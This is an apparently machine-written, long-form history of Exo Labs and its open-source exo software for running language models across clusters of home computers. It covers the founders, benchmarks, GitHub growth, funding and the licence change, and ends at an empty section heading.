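# Exo Labs: its founding, growth and first two years

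## The founders, Oxford and the first months of 2024

Exo Labs is a London company that makes exo, an open-source program for running large AI models across several ordinary computers. Alex Cheema and Mohamed Baioumy, who both studied at Oxford, founded it in March 2024. The program runs open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and use. Engineers call running a trained model "inference".

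Downloading such a model is easy, but fitting it into a computer's memory often isn't. The memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. For a model with 70 billion parameters at the usual precision of 16 bits, or 2 bytes, that gives

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which costs some accuracy, gives

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB.

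The text that the model is working on takes up additional memory. EXO Labs' *Transparent Benchmarks* lists a Mac with an M4 Pro chip and 24 GB of memory among the machines the company tested in late 2024. One of these Macs can't hold either the 4-bit or the 16-bit version of the model. Two could hold the 4-bit version, while the 16-bit version would need at least six, which would have almost no memory to spare.

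Macs suit this work because their processor and graphics chip share the same memory, called unified memory. On most other computers, a fast graphics card has its own memory, and cards with a lot of it are expensive. VentureBeat put the price of one Nvidia H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Exo connects several computers into a cluster that runs one model, with each computer holding part of it. Speed is usually measured in tokens, or fragments of words, per second. In late 2024 Cheema reported that a cluster of Apple's small desktop computers ran Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, at 8 tokens per second, which is about as fast as most people read.

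### The two founders

Cheema worked in games and crypto before AI. According to Live Forever Club's *Alex Cheema*, a biography from May 2025, he co-founded a start-up at 16 that made bots for games such as Clash of Clans and RuneScape. He studied physics at Oxford. As chief technology officer of GamingForGood, he worked on live video streaming and a mobile game that let players earn money. He then built trading infrastructure at Portofino for decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and brokers. Much of this was distributed-systems engineering, which involves getting many machines to work together over unreliable connections. Cheema told VentureBeat that slow links between devices had given him problems much like those in his earlier jobs.

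Baioumy's background is in robotics. He told University College, Oxford, in its *Profile* (2021) that he took his first degree at TU Delft in the Netherlands, then started a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in 2019 without doing a master's. He described his research there as making robots "reason about safety" and do their tasks efficiently. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) is typical of this work. Active inference is a mathematical framework from neuroscience that roboticists use to control robots. The existing controller gave a biased estimate of the robot's own state. The team proposed a version without that bias and tested it on a simulated two-joint arm and a real seven-joint one, where it did better.

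The Oxford Robotics Institute's page *Mohamed Baioumy* still lists him as a student, but he was presenting himself as a PhD by February 2024, so he presumably finished the degree between 2021 and that date. CoinDesk's conference biography, *Mohamed Baioumy*, also mentions a Dutch moon rover, a hydrogen car and "multiple crypto start-ups", without naming any of them.

### The AI x Crypto Primer

The two men's first public joint work was *AI x Crypto Primer* (Baioumy and Cheema, 2024), a 131-page report for people in the crypto business, dated 29 February. It covers the overlap of AI and crypto, and nearly half of it is a directory of more than 150 projects. They used "crypto" to mean cryptography in general as well as blockchains.

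Baioumy and Cheema wrote that many projects combine AI and crypto "in superficial ways". Their main argument is that a project counts as a real combination only if at least one of the two technologies makes the other work better. A model that can answer encrypted prompts, so that its operator never sees them, meets this test, but a chatbot company that merely accepts payment in cryptocurrency does not. They also classified projects by which technology helped the other, and by whether it changed the other's inner workings ("internal") or only supported it from outside ("external"). They expected new capabilities to come mostly from the internal kind. Paying people in tokens to lend their graphics processors to a network is external, and the main difficulty there is economic.

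That makes their interest in decentralised computing a little surprising, because by their own test it belongs to the less ambitious half. They reached it through the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that over 70 years general methods backed by more computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise. Baioumy and Cheema concluded that decentralised AI needs very large networks of machines, and pointed to companies such as Akash that were assembling them. But the same lesson favours whoever owns the most chips, and in 2024 that was a few companies, whose data centres joined the chips with very fast links. The Primer concedes much of the difficulty, noting that each step of training depends on the last and that a model split across processors needs constant communication between them.

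Inference looked more promising to them because it takes far less computing than training and is easier to divide, which, they noted, "might present an opportunity for small idle compute (e.g. laptops and phones)". The remark is one sentence in an appendix on how machine learning works, and the surrounding text doesn't mention a product. Exo later developed around this opportunity.

The chapter on open-source AI, which the authors marked as a draft, is more of a manifesto. They feared a world in which a few big companies control the most powerful tool ever made, and argued that open models would bring competition and let developers adapt AI to their own needs. They also expected governments to find open-source AI hard to regulate, and counted this as an advantage over OpenAI, though a reader worried about misuse would see it as a drawback. They replied to that worry that openness brings in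 more good actors to counter the bad ones, but gave no evidence. They thought open-source AI lacked talent, computing power and data, and that crypto would supply them. Tokens would reward contributors, networks that anyone could use without permission would provide computing power, and people who gathered data would be paid for it.

The part about computing is the weakest. They wrote that developers on such networks could "freely use as much compute as they need". Removing a gatekeeper does let in people a cloud provider might refuse, and new suppliers may lower prices, but it doesn't create chips, and someone still has to pay for them. Using hardware that people have already bought avoids part of this problem, and the two founders took that approach within weeks.

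### HomeDAO

Baioumy and Cheema thanked ten "fellow HomeDAO members" in their acknowledgements, so both were members too. In crypto, a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members run it by voting. In practice, HomeDAO was a set of shared houses in Oxford, and later also London, where people lived together while starting crypto companies.

Jack Chong, a final-year student of philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, advertised for housemates to join what he called Britain's first "hacker house" for young founders, the student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Oxford's first 'hacker house'*. He named it the RICH house, for Rebellious, Intellectually Curious Hustlers. In his manifesto, he accused the university of "thinking and talking with no doing". By August 2022 he was about to expand to five houses under the name Oxford Crypto Village, according to the Christ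 Church, Oxford alumni notice *Jack Chong (2019)* (2022). The sponsors were crypto companies such as Consensys and NEAR, and the family office of the financier Alan Howard. They paid for the residents' accommodation in full and gave them projects to work on.

HomeDAO says it launched in November 2022. Applicants went through an interview with members, then a visit, then an anonymous vote. It credited its members with more than $100 million in company value, based on investors' valuations and its own count. Many members had links to the university, but this was not required for entry. In its answers to applicants, HomeDAO's *Year-round residency for web3 founders* mentions graduates, undergraduates from other cities and people who had dropped out of school.

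Cheema was also connected to this circle through his projects. In January 2024 the blockchain project Aleph Zero (2024) sponsored a HomeDAO house and listed three projects under way there. Two of them were Graphite, a tool for querying blockchain data in a few lines of Python, and Tanuki, which scores the creditworthiness of a crypto wallet without exposing its owner's data. AI Engineer's *Alex Cheema*, a speaker biography from 2026, lists both as his. Projects of Cheema's were therefore still in crypto a few weeks before the Primer and about two months before Exo Labs. Aleph Zero accurately described HomeDAO as a start-up society based in Oxford, though a few lines earlier it had wrongly called it an initiative "at Oxford University".

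### From a protocol for phones to a protein model

VentureBeat gives March 2024 as the founding date. The first public description of the new venture that can be dated precisely is from 24 April, when Baioumy spoke at a workshop for people building "at the intersection of crypto and AI", hosted by the crypto investment firm Archetype. Archetype's *Crypto x AI Day* (2024) introduces him as the founder of Exo and does not mention Cheema. It calls Exo an "edge AI protocol" that would let phones, laptops and smartwatches run language models locally and securely. "Edge" means on the user's own device. In crypto, a "protocol" is a shared set of rules that a network runs on, and the word suggests that the founders, or at least their hosts, still saw Exo as related to the projects in the Primer.

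A smartwatch has very little memory, so a plan like that needs small models as well as shared ones. The company's first known code, released in April 2024, focused on small models. It was MLX-BitNet, a version for Apple's chips of BitNet, a Microsoft Research design (MLX is Apple's machine learning framework for those chips).

Each weight in a BitNet model is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, compared with the 16 bits of an ordinary weight. At that rate the 70-billion-parameter model above would need about 14 GB and fit on the 24 GB Mac alone. Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. With ternary weights, as EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* explains, the computer doesn't need to multiply, because it can add the input, subtract it or skip it. In *1-bit AI Infra*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured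 speed-ups of 2.37 to 6.17 times on the type of processor found in most PCs, using software written for the purpose.

A model has to be trained this way, because rounding a finished model's weights to three values generally ruins it. At the end of 2024 Exo Labs noted that no large open BitNet model existed, and it planned to train one in 2025. The ternary language models of up to 8 billion parameters that appeared in April 2026 came from another company. According to Prism ML's *Ternary Bonsai 4B mlx 2bit* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version takes up 0.86 GB, while an ordinary model of that size needs about 8 GB. MLX-BitNet was also an early, unfinished version. SourcePulse's *mlx-bitnet by exo-explore* lists a faster version of the core arithmetic as "in progress" and a compact storage format as "not started", so users would not have got the full saving.

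Baioumy did help train a small model with ternary weights, but for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns patterns in these chains much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. In *2Bits of Protein*, Turnbull, Baioumy and Deane (2024) wanted a model that would run on a laptop, so that laboratories could keep their data private and avoid cloud bills. They compared their ternary model with ESM-2, a widely used protein model, on the ProteinGym benchmark, and presented the work at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

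Turnbull and colleagues reported "comparable performance" and discussed how a ternary model might come to outperform ESM-2, so theirs evidently hadn't. ESM-2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, as *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) notes, and they compared their model with the smallest. At 16 bits that version takes up about 16 MB, which any laptop can already hold. The experiment is decent evidence that ternary weights can work for proteins, but it couldn't show whether they also work at sizes where memory runs out. Exo Labs later claimed the model was the "first ever" BitNet for protein modelling.

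### How the company tells its beginnings

By the end of 2024, after the public release of exo in July, three versions of the founding story had been published. Cheema told VentureBeat that he had been doing machine-learning research on an old MacBook, which was slow, and wondered whether he could use his other devices and some old ones from friends to cut a day's run to a few hours. In *Transparent Benchmarks*, the company wrote that "a few university students" had pooled whatever devices they had because single machines were too slow and had too little memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* described a "somewhat mysterious" organisation, formed by researchers and engineers from Oxford University, that had come out of stealth in September.

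The first two accounts agree that the founders lacked hardware for their own experiments and connected the devices they already had. But the accounts don't quite fit the dates. By February 2024 Cheema was signing himself as a physics alumnus and Baioumy as a PhD, so "students" must refer to an earlier time, refer to friends, or be used loosely. The September date is harder to accept, because Baioumy had presented Exo by name in April and the code had been public since July. At most, the company made a more formal announcement in September.

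Cheema's story is about speed, but joining machines as exo did in 2024 mainly adds memory. In the company's own tests, a single request ran slower on three Macs than on one, provided the model fitted on one. Several requests at once ran faster, so a batch of experiments could have gained in the way Cheema describes. None of the three versions mentions the Primer, HomeDAO or the "protocol" of April 2024, although VentureBeat does mention Cheema's crypto jobs. Leaving them out makes the story simpler and probably more appealing to readers who distrust crypto.

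The company's "Oxford roots" include several ties between people. Both founders have Oxford degrees, and both belonged to a community of founders in the city. There was also a research connection. Oliver Turnbull, first author of the protein paper, was a doctoral student at the university. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group lists him from 2022 to 2026, and his co-author Charlotte Deane leads that group. Baioumy and Cheema had already thanked Turnbull for his comments on the Primer. Neither the founders' biographies nor the company's account of its origins mentions a formal link such as university money, a licence on university inventions or spin-out status. Baioumy's scholarship and public research grant at Oxford paid for his doctorate in robotics.

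## How the exo code spread on GitHub

Exo Labs created a GitHub repository for exo's code and change history on 24 June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *exo-explore/exo*. The company opened it to the public in July. By the time exo supported Llama 3.1, which Meta released late that month, the developers had recorded 190 changes, and they still warned users to expect bugs.

### What the first version did

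EXO Labs used the repository's README, its introductory page, to tell readers to "Forget expensive NVIDIA GPUs" (graphics processors) and combine the phones, tablets and computers they already had. Users started exo with the same short command on each machine, and the machines found one another over the local network without manual configuration.

Many programs that spread work over several computers have a master machine that assigns tasks to the rest. Exo had none, and any device connected to the network could take part. At first, though, only the last machine in the chain could answer requests through exo's programming interface. That interface copied ChatGPT's, so a developer could switch an existing application to exo by changing one line of code.

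Exo also decided which machine would hold which part of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. By default, exo gave each machine a share of the layers in proportion to its memory:

layers on a machine = total layers × (its memory ÷ memory of all machines).

If an 80-layer model is split across three computers with 64, 32 and 32 GB of memory (128 GB in total), the first computer gets 80 × 64/128 = 40 layers and the others get 20 each. The README called this way of splitting "optimal", but the default formula does not include each machine's speed.

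The company's only hardware requirement was enough total memory for the model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. In the later README that Ecosyste.ms preserved, the company suggested running it on two MacBook Airs with 8 GB each, or on two Raspberry Pi boards with 4 GB each plus an 8 GB Mac mini. It wrote that these combinations had more than 16 GB, but they have exactly 16 GB, which leaves no memory for the operating systems or the text the model is processing.

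### Why a second Mac can slow things down

Exo used pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a consecutive block of the model's layers. If three Macs share a model, the first runs the user's text through its block and sends the resulting list of numbers, called activations, to the second. The second Mac runs these through its own block and sends the result to the third, which finishes the calculation and produces a token. The process then repeats from the first Mac, because computing each token requires the previous one.

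The activations are small. In a Hacker News discussion of exo, Cheema put them at about 32 KB per token for Llama 3 70B, which a 1-gigabit-per-second home network can carry in about a quarter of a millisecond. The bigger problem is latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. Over the internet, Cheema wrote, "latency will kill you", so exo started with local networks. That was a considerable retreat from the worldwide computing networks he and Baioumy had discussed in their Primer a few months earlier.

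In December 2024 EXO Labs measured the effect with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to fit easily on one machine. It used one, two and three Macs with M4 Pro chips and 24 GB of memory each, and got these speeds in tokens per second:

| Number of Macs | One request at a time | Several requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 95.7 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 108.8 |

With one request at a time, a single Mac took about 20.3 milliseconds per token (1 second ÷ 49.3), two Macs took 22.5 and three took 25.2. The amount of calculation was the same each time and only one Mac worked at any moment, so each extra Mac only added 2 to 3 milliseconds of delay.

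Sending several requests at once keeps more of the Macs busy, because the first Mac can start on another request while the second works on the first. Two Macs nearly doubled total throughput, but adding a third raised it by only another 14%, to 108.8 tokens per second, against a theoretical maximum of about 148. The company called this "closer to linear scaling", which is fair for two Macs but overstates the gain from the third.

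The table may also make clusters look better than they are. The single Mac has the same speed in both columns, which suggests that it handled its requests one after another. But one machine can process several requests together, known as batching, by reading each weight from memory once and using it for all of them. In a user's test from 2026, oMLX's *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct*, one M4 Pro Mac with 24 GB produced 60 tokens per second for one request, 113.7 for two and 130.9 for four. That is faster than exo's three-Mac cluster. The comparison is rough because the software was newer and the precision of the weights may have differed, but it shows that much of the gain from several requests doesn't require a second computer.

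Someone chatting with a model usually sends one request at a time. If the model fit on one computer, adding a second with exo made those answers slower. A second computer helped when the model was too large for the first. It could also shorten the total time needed for many requests, such as summarising a batch of documents. The company was exploring tensor parallelism, which splits the work inside each layer, to speed up single requests.

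Its test used identical Macs, the easy case. The company wrote in the README that adding weaker devices would slow down single requests but increase total output, which isn't always true under the default split. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token on one Mac, two such Macs each handle half of it in 10 milliseconds and can reach 100 tokens per second with enough requests. If a third device has the same memory but is five times slower, each machine gets a third of the layers. The slow device needs 33 milliseconds for its share and the others have to wait for it, so the total drops to 30 tokens per second. The company acknowledged that mixed hardware would need "a more sophisticated scheduler".

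### The launch and the first users

The launch video of 15 July 2024 showed Llama 3 70B running on an iPhone, an iPad, a Samsung phone, two MacBook Pros and two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *New software lets you run a private AI cluster at home*. This was good evidence that exo could connect very different devices, though the demonstration may not have needed all of them. The two graphics cards have 24 GB each, so they could have held the 4-bit version of the model on their own.

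Readers of Tom's Hardware noticed other problems. One pointed out that the same money would buy a proper AI graphics processor, and another asked about the speed. A third reported running Llama 3 70B at 3.33 tokens per second on a single PC with one graphics card.

On Hacker News, Cheema wrote that the team hadn't expected the project to "blow up so soon". They had tested it mostly on MacBooks and Mac minis. The iPhone code was broken because the main program was changing so fast, with more than 20 changes in the previous day. One user complained that exo failed to start because it tried to load Apple's machine learning framework even on computers that couldn't run it. The same user wished the maintainers had been clearer that some of the code in the video wasn't public. Cheema asked for patience and promised that in three months exo would be as simple to run as Dropbox.

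Another user tried exo on two MacBook Pros, one with 64 GB of memory and the other with 128 GB, and got exactly the same speed as with one. Cheema asked for a bug report, and someone else called the result "hilariously bad". It may not have been a bug, because pipeline parallelism could not have increased the speed if the model fitted on one laptop and the user sent one request at a time. But the slogan about "one powerful GPU" had given people good reason to expect more speed, and the README had no speed figures that would have shown otherwise.

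The longest argument in the thread was about whether to run models at home at all. Critics said that cloud services were faster and often free, and that $100 of access to the best model was a better deal than a Mac Studio costing $2,000 to $7,000. Supporters wanted to keep private material, such as a lifelong diary, off other people's servers, or to experiment on machines they already owned. Privacy is a strong reason to run models locally, but it applies equally to a model on a single computer. Spare hardware is a weaker reason to use exo than it sounds, because models too big for one computer usually need more memory than a few old laptops have.

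Later testers were not much more positive. In early 2025, CNX Software's *exo software* described installing exo on a Linux laptop, fixing an error caused by a missing library, and downloading two Llama models with about 1 billion parameters each. Exo used all 16 GB of memory and the laptop froze, even after a restart. A model of that size needs only about 2 GB at 16 bits, so the software or its setup was probably at fault. The reviewer never tested a cluster. In August 2025, a commenter on Hacker News called home clusters built with exo impractical because large models ran at single-digit speeds on hardware that was still expensive.

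Exo's promised support for phones remained mostly undelivered. TechRadar's *BitTorrent for LLM* reported in 2025 that exo could run "even on old smartphones". Yet in the README that spring, the company still told iPhone users to email Cheema for the code, because it didn't want complaints about a version it knew was faulty.

### Demonstrations that drew the press

Exo got its most useful publicity from running models on Macs. In November 2024 Cheema connected four Mac minis with Apple's new M4 chip to a MacBook Pro with the more powerful M4 Max. The cluster ran Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a coding model, at 18 tokens per second and Nemotron at 8. VentureBeat put the cost at around $5,000, but the prices it listed add up to $3,995, with the Mac minis at $599 each and the MacBook Pro at $1,599. The laptop's price looks low for one with an M4 Max, so $5,000 may be closer to the real cost.

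The runs showed that a few desktop machines could run these models at a usable speed. VentureBeat wrote that they also showed how such machines could handle training, but Cheema had only run models that were already trained. The article's comparison with an Nvidia H100 covered price but not speed. The smaller model may not have needed a cluster. At 4 bits it takes up about 16 GB, so a laptop with enough memory could have run it alone, perhaps faster than the cluster did.

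The same article reported that two MacBook Pros with M3 chips had run Llama 3.1 405B at more than 5 tokens per second. This model needs about 202 GB even at 4 bits, so each laptop must have had over 100 GB of memory, far more than most everyday devices have. The speed is also hard to explain. The machines have to read all the weights once to produce a token, and Apple's fastest M3 laptops read about 400 GB per second. Since the laptops work in turn, a single request should take at least half a second per token, which limits the speed to about 2 tokens per second. The reported figure may count several requests together, or come from a more heavily compressed model. The headline of Huang's earlier article, *Home AI Cluster of PCs and Tablets Runs 400B Model*, was premature, since the article described developers who were preparing for the 405B model before Meta had released it.

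At the end of the year the company published a series of posts called "12 days of EXO", with videos and invitations to its online community. The first post covered the three-Mac test, others covered the company's training research, and one announced a coming change of licence. In the licence post, EXO Labs' *2024 Wrapped* (2024), the company wrote that AI developed in the open could equal or surpass what companies keep closed, and claimed to have proved this "by running DeepSeek on regular Mac Minis". The model was DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Running it proves that the machines had enough memory between them, but whether the model is as good as a closed one depends on DeepSeek's work.

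The phrase "regular Mac minis" also omits the number of machines. At 4 bits, the model takes up about 336 GB, which would fill the memory of 14 Mac minis with 24 GB each. Still, DeepSeek V3 suits a cluster like this. It uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs a lot of memory but relatively little calculation.

For the fourth day of the series, EXO Labs ran its demonstration on a 1990s PC, a Windows 98 machine with a Pentium II processor and 128 MB of memory that it bought on eBay for £118.88. Modern USB keyboards and mice didn't work, so the team found older ones. They copied files to the machine with FTP, a decades-old transfer method, and compiled the code with a 26-year-old compiler. The code was a modified version of llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs small models built like Llama.

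A model with 260,000 parameters generated a story at 39.31 tokens per second, and one with 15 million parameters ran at 1.03. The company estimated a speed of 0.0093 tokens per second for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, by running the part of the model that fitted in memory and measuring how fast the disk could supply the rest. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take about three hours.

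The news site TechSpot called the model "powerful" and reported the estimate as if the team had run the billion-parameter model. It also credited Exo Labs with developing BitNet, which is a Microsoft design. The model that ran quickly was nearly 4,000 times smaller than the billion-parameter one and could do little except tell simple stories. The company's slogan, "If it runs on 25-year-old hardware, then it runs anywhere", is true only of models that small. The test used one computer and code separate from exo, so it didn't show how well exo ran a cluster.

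### Counting the stars

GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star, and exo collected stars quickly. In *2024's Biggest Open-Source Projects from Startups*, a list from the venture capital firm Felicis, Myers credited exo with 17,500 stars, the 14th-highest count among projects that start-ups had launched in 2024. Exo was the only British project in the top 20.

Later counts come from sites that copy GitHub's figures: AIbars' *Exo*, SourcePulse's *exo*, RepoHot's *exo* and Star History's *exo-explore/exo*. Each daily gain below is the average since the previous row, using a mid-month date where the exact day is unknown. The list that includes the 3 November figure gives no year, but the figure fits only 2025.

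| Date | Stars | Average gain per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | about 2,500 | – | Huang |
| End of 2024 | 17,500 | about 90 | Myers |
| 7 May 2025 | 28,005 | about 80 | Ecosyste.ms |
| September 2025 | 31,300 | about 25 | AIbars |
| 3 November 2025 | 32,234 | about 20 | Ecosyste.ms |
| April 2026 | 43,477 | about 70 | SourcePulse |
| 8 June 2026 | 45,200 | about 30 | RepoHot |
| August 2026 | 47,000 | about 25 | EXO Labs |
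| 1 November 2026 | 48,100 | about 15 | Star History |

Exo's popularity sometimes rose in large bursts, although VentureBeat wrote in 2024 that it had climbed "steadily". Star History lists the days on which exo appeared on GitHub's Trending page, which ranks projects by recent attention. The first listed run was from 28 September to 3 October 2024, which may be why Tom's Hardware thought the company had emerged in September. During the week of the M4 cluster, exo reached second place among projects in all programming languages. It came first on 23 January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and again from 21 to 23 December 2025, around the release of a rebuilt exo.

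The Windows 98 test had far less effect on GitHub, despite all the articles. Exo ranked no higher than 12th at the time, and only among projects in Python, its main programming language. The separate repository for the Windows 98 code had 349 stars by August 2026. People who enjoyed the story evidently didn't look for software to run, whereas the Mac cluster was something readers could try themselves.

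Starring a repository takes one click, and people usually leave the star in place, so the star count doesn't show how many people installed exo, got a cluster working or kept using it. The count doesn't track the code's development either, since exo gained about 3,300 stars between May and September 2025, during a halt in public code updates that had begun in March. Forks, which are users' own copies of the repository, rose from 1,745 in May 2025 to about 3,600 in November 2026. Forking takes a little more intent than starring, but many people do nothing further with their copy.

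There is some evidence that people were using exo. Cheema told VentureBeat in November 2024 that several companies were already running it, though he didn't name them. In May 2025 the repository had 397 open issues, which are reports and requests that users and developers file on GitHub. Many presumably came from people who had tried the program and run into trouble.

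## How the company is organised and paid for

Cheema is the chief executive of Exo Labs and Baioumy is its co-founder, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people who build AI software. VentureBeat first reported that Cheema lived in Dubai, then corrected the article because he had only been visiting.

Most of what is known about the rest of the team comes from an undated job advertisement, *Founding Engineer @ EXO*. Exo Labs probably wrote it in the second half of 2025, since it cites more than 30,000 GitHub stars. The team was small and worked together in an office near Tower Bridge in London. The company described this as "SF [San Francisco] culture, but in London", and listed Oxford, Cambridge, the International Mathematical Olympiad and the trading firm Jane Street among the team's backgrounds.

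A founding engineer is one of a start-up's first hires and usually takes part of the pay in shares. In its advertisement, Exo Labs offered "generous equity", private health insurance, a well-equipped Mac, and dinner and taxis for anyone working late, but warned that "most people should not join". The advertisement doesn't include a headcount or any names. Oliver Turnbull wrote the protein paper with Baioumy, but that doesn't show that he worked for the company.

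The company's legal form is less clear. British limited companies must file their directors' names, share issues and annual accounts with Companies House, the public register. Those filings would show who owns Exo Labs and give some idea of how much it has raised. But finding them requires the company's registered name or number, and its website and the advertisement give only its trading name. The London office could also belong to a subsidiary of a foreign company, a common arrangement among start-ups with American investors. The directors and the founders' shareholdings are therefore unconfirmed, and the company may not have been incorporated in March 2024, when VentureBeat says it was founded.

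### Investors

In November 2024 VentureBeat reported that Exo Labs had raised an undisclosed amount from private investors. It didn't name the investors or say whether the money came in one round or several. No investor, amount or grant appears to have become public since.

Some sources could be mistaken for evidence of Exo Labs' funding. The venture firm F4 Fund has a short profile of Exo, but it doesn't mention an investment, and such firms often keep notes on companies they haven't backed. Archetype invited Baioumy to speak in April 2024, but that doesn't show that it invested. Other sources are about companies with nearly the same name. VCBacked's *ExoLabs* lists a grant from August 2021, but that company is in Zürich. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) announced a €5 million round for Exo Lab Italia, a biotech company that makes products from plants. The announcement came three months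 after the VentureBeat article, so the round is easy to mistake for Exo Labs' own.

Without a figure, it is hard to tell how long the company could last with no customers. Its costs are probably low for an AI company, since its main product runs models that others have trained, on computers that its users buy. Cheema said in a 2026 talk that the company was evaluating hardware and not making its own chips (AI Engineer, *Frontier AI at Home*, 2026). He said that enough Mac Studios (Apple's larger desktop computers) to run a very large model would cost about $40,000. An experienced engineer in London costs more than that each year, so most of the money presumably goes on salaries.

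### What the company sells

Anyone can download exo for free, and a customer who paid for a copy could legally give it away, so the company has to earn money from something other than the open-source program. In the README from exo's first period, EXO Labs invited businesses interested in running exo to get in touch.

By November 2024 Exo Labs had a more definite offer, which was to install its software on Macs and ship them to companies with what VentureBeat called a "high tolerance for experimentation". VentureBeat expected a full enterprise product within a year, but didn't describe its features or price. It thought the likely buyers were businesses that wanted to save money and those in heavily regulated industries that couldn't easily send their data to a cloud provider.

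Installing machines for each customer can bring in money early, but every new customer takes up more of the engineers' time. That may explain why Exo Labs wrote in the job advertisement that demand from businesses was so strong that "we're turning customers away". A small team without a finished product could have had to do this after only a few serious enquiries. The company did not say how many customers or how much revenue it had, and it had a reason to sound busy when it was recruiting. It also claimed more than a million downloads without defining a download. Such counts can include repeat installations and downloads by automated systems, so a million downloads could come from far fewer people.

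In 2026, Exo Labs' website invites organisations to "Deploy for your team" through an enquiry form that asks about their models, hardware and needs. The site also gives a sales email address, but it shows no prices and doesn't describe a separate enterprise edition. This looks closer to the made-to-order service of 2024 than to the packaged product expected for 2025, although the company may describe such a product to customers privately. Exo Labs also owns local.ai, a website that helps people choose hardware and models.

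Cheema's own figures suggest that saving money is a weak reason to buy a cluster for the largest models. He estimated that the $40,000 set-up would produce about 20 tokens per second, when cloud users expect something nearer 50. If it ran day and night for three years, it would produce

20 tokens × 86,400 seconds × 1,095 days ≈ 1.9 billion tokens.

That works out at about $21 of hardware per million tokens, before electricity. Few owners would keep the hardware that busy, and Cheema said he used his own cluster fairly little. At a tenth of full use, the cost would be over $210 per million tokens. Running several requests at once would lower it, but only cloud companies can count on having several, because they combine requests from many customers.

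Cheema answered that one person's request can set several AI agents working at once, which gives a home cluster some of the same efficiency. He also expected models to keep learning from their users, so that each person would eventually have a model with different weights. A cloud company couldn't then combine its customers' requests in the usual way, and Cheema thought this might improve the economics of local machines tenfold compared with the cloud. That depends on the whole model changing for each user, because if only a small part changes, the cloud company can still share most of the work.

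At the time, Cheema recommended such hardware mainly to people who wanted to experiment. He hoped that within eighteen months a fast home machine with a nearly state-of-the-art model might cost about $5,000, but he called this an estimate. A large consumer market is therefore some way off, and until then businesses with private data are the more plausible customers.

Cheema was also sceptical of paying owners to rent out their idle computers. He and Baioumy had covered such networks at length in their Primer. By 2026 he preferred the idea of selling finished work, such as a cheap service that completes a task within 24 hours using whichever clusters are free. Each cluster would hold a whole model and take separate tasks, so no model would have to be split over the slow internet. An audience member pointed out that industrial operators had eventually driven most home miners out of cryptocurrency.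 Cheema replied that a home AI machine is useful to its owner even if it never earns anything. His service would need a great many clusters to be worthwhile, and he was not working on it yet.

### The change of licence

Exo Labs first released exo under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which allows commercial use and requires people to make the source code available only if they pass the program on to someone else. A bank can modify exo and run it on its own computers without publishing anything, but a manufacturer that sells computers with a modified version has to offer buyers the source code of that version and let them change and share it under the same licence. VentureBeat's summary of the terms was stricter than the licence itself, saying that commercial use was allowed as long as the user made the source code available.

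This rule, known as copyleft, stops a company from improving a free program and selling the result as a closed product. Many businesses dislike it because they may have to release much of their own software if they build a GPL program into it. Some legal departments forbid the GPL for this reason.

In December 2024 EXO Labs announced that it would move to "a more open license" early in 2025, but didn't name the new licence. It said it was making the change because it believed AI infrastructure should be open to everyone. It asked everyone who had contributed code to join a Discord chat channel, where it would coordinate the change.

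The company had to involve them because contributors to an open-source project normally keep the copyright in their code. By contributing to exo, they had given everyone permission to use their code under the GPL, but not under other terms. A participant in *Switch to OSL-3.0 license*, a GitHub discussion in an unrelated project, explained that contributors can't withdraw permission they have already given, but can agree to an additional licence. For example, Solus, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, asked its contributors for explicit consent, which they could give in a GitHub comment, with their next contribution or by email (*Clearing up the fog*, 2026). If someone refuses or can't be found, a project generally has to remove or rewrite that person's code.

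Exo Labs missed its early 2025 target for changing the licence. Ecosyste.ms still recorded the GPL on 7 May 2025. By February 2026 its copy of the README carried an Apache License 2.0 badge, so the licence changed between those dates. It is unclear how the company settled the question of contributors' consent. It may have needed fewer agreements than it expected, because by then it had rebuilt the program, and code written from scratch belongs to whoever wrote it. Its GitHub page has an archived repository called "ex-exo" beside the current one. The company would still have needed permission from the contributors whose older code it kept.

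Under the Apache licence, a manufacturer could sell a modified exo without showing anyone its changes. It would only have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it had altered. This freedom probably makes exo easier to sell to businesses. The licence also lets Exo Labs build closed products on code from outside contributors, which would have required their consent under the GPL.

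Whether the switch to the Apache licence makes exo "more open" depends on whose freedom counts. The GPL guaranteed that people who received an improved version of exo could inspect and change it, but the Apache licence doesn't. A larger company could now add better features to exo and compete with Exo Labs using a closed version. Exo Labs evidently decided that wider adoption was worth this risk, although it mentioned only the principle of openness in its announcement.

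### Who controls the models

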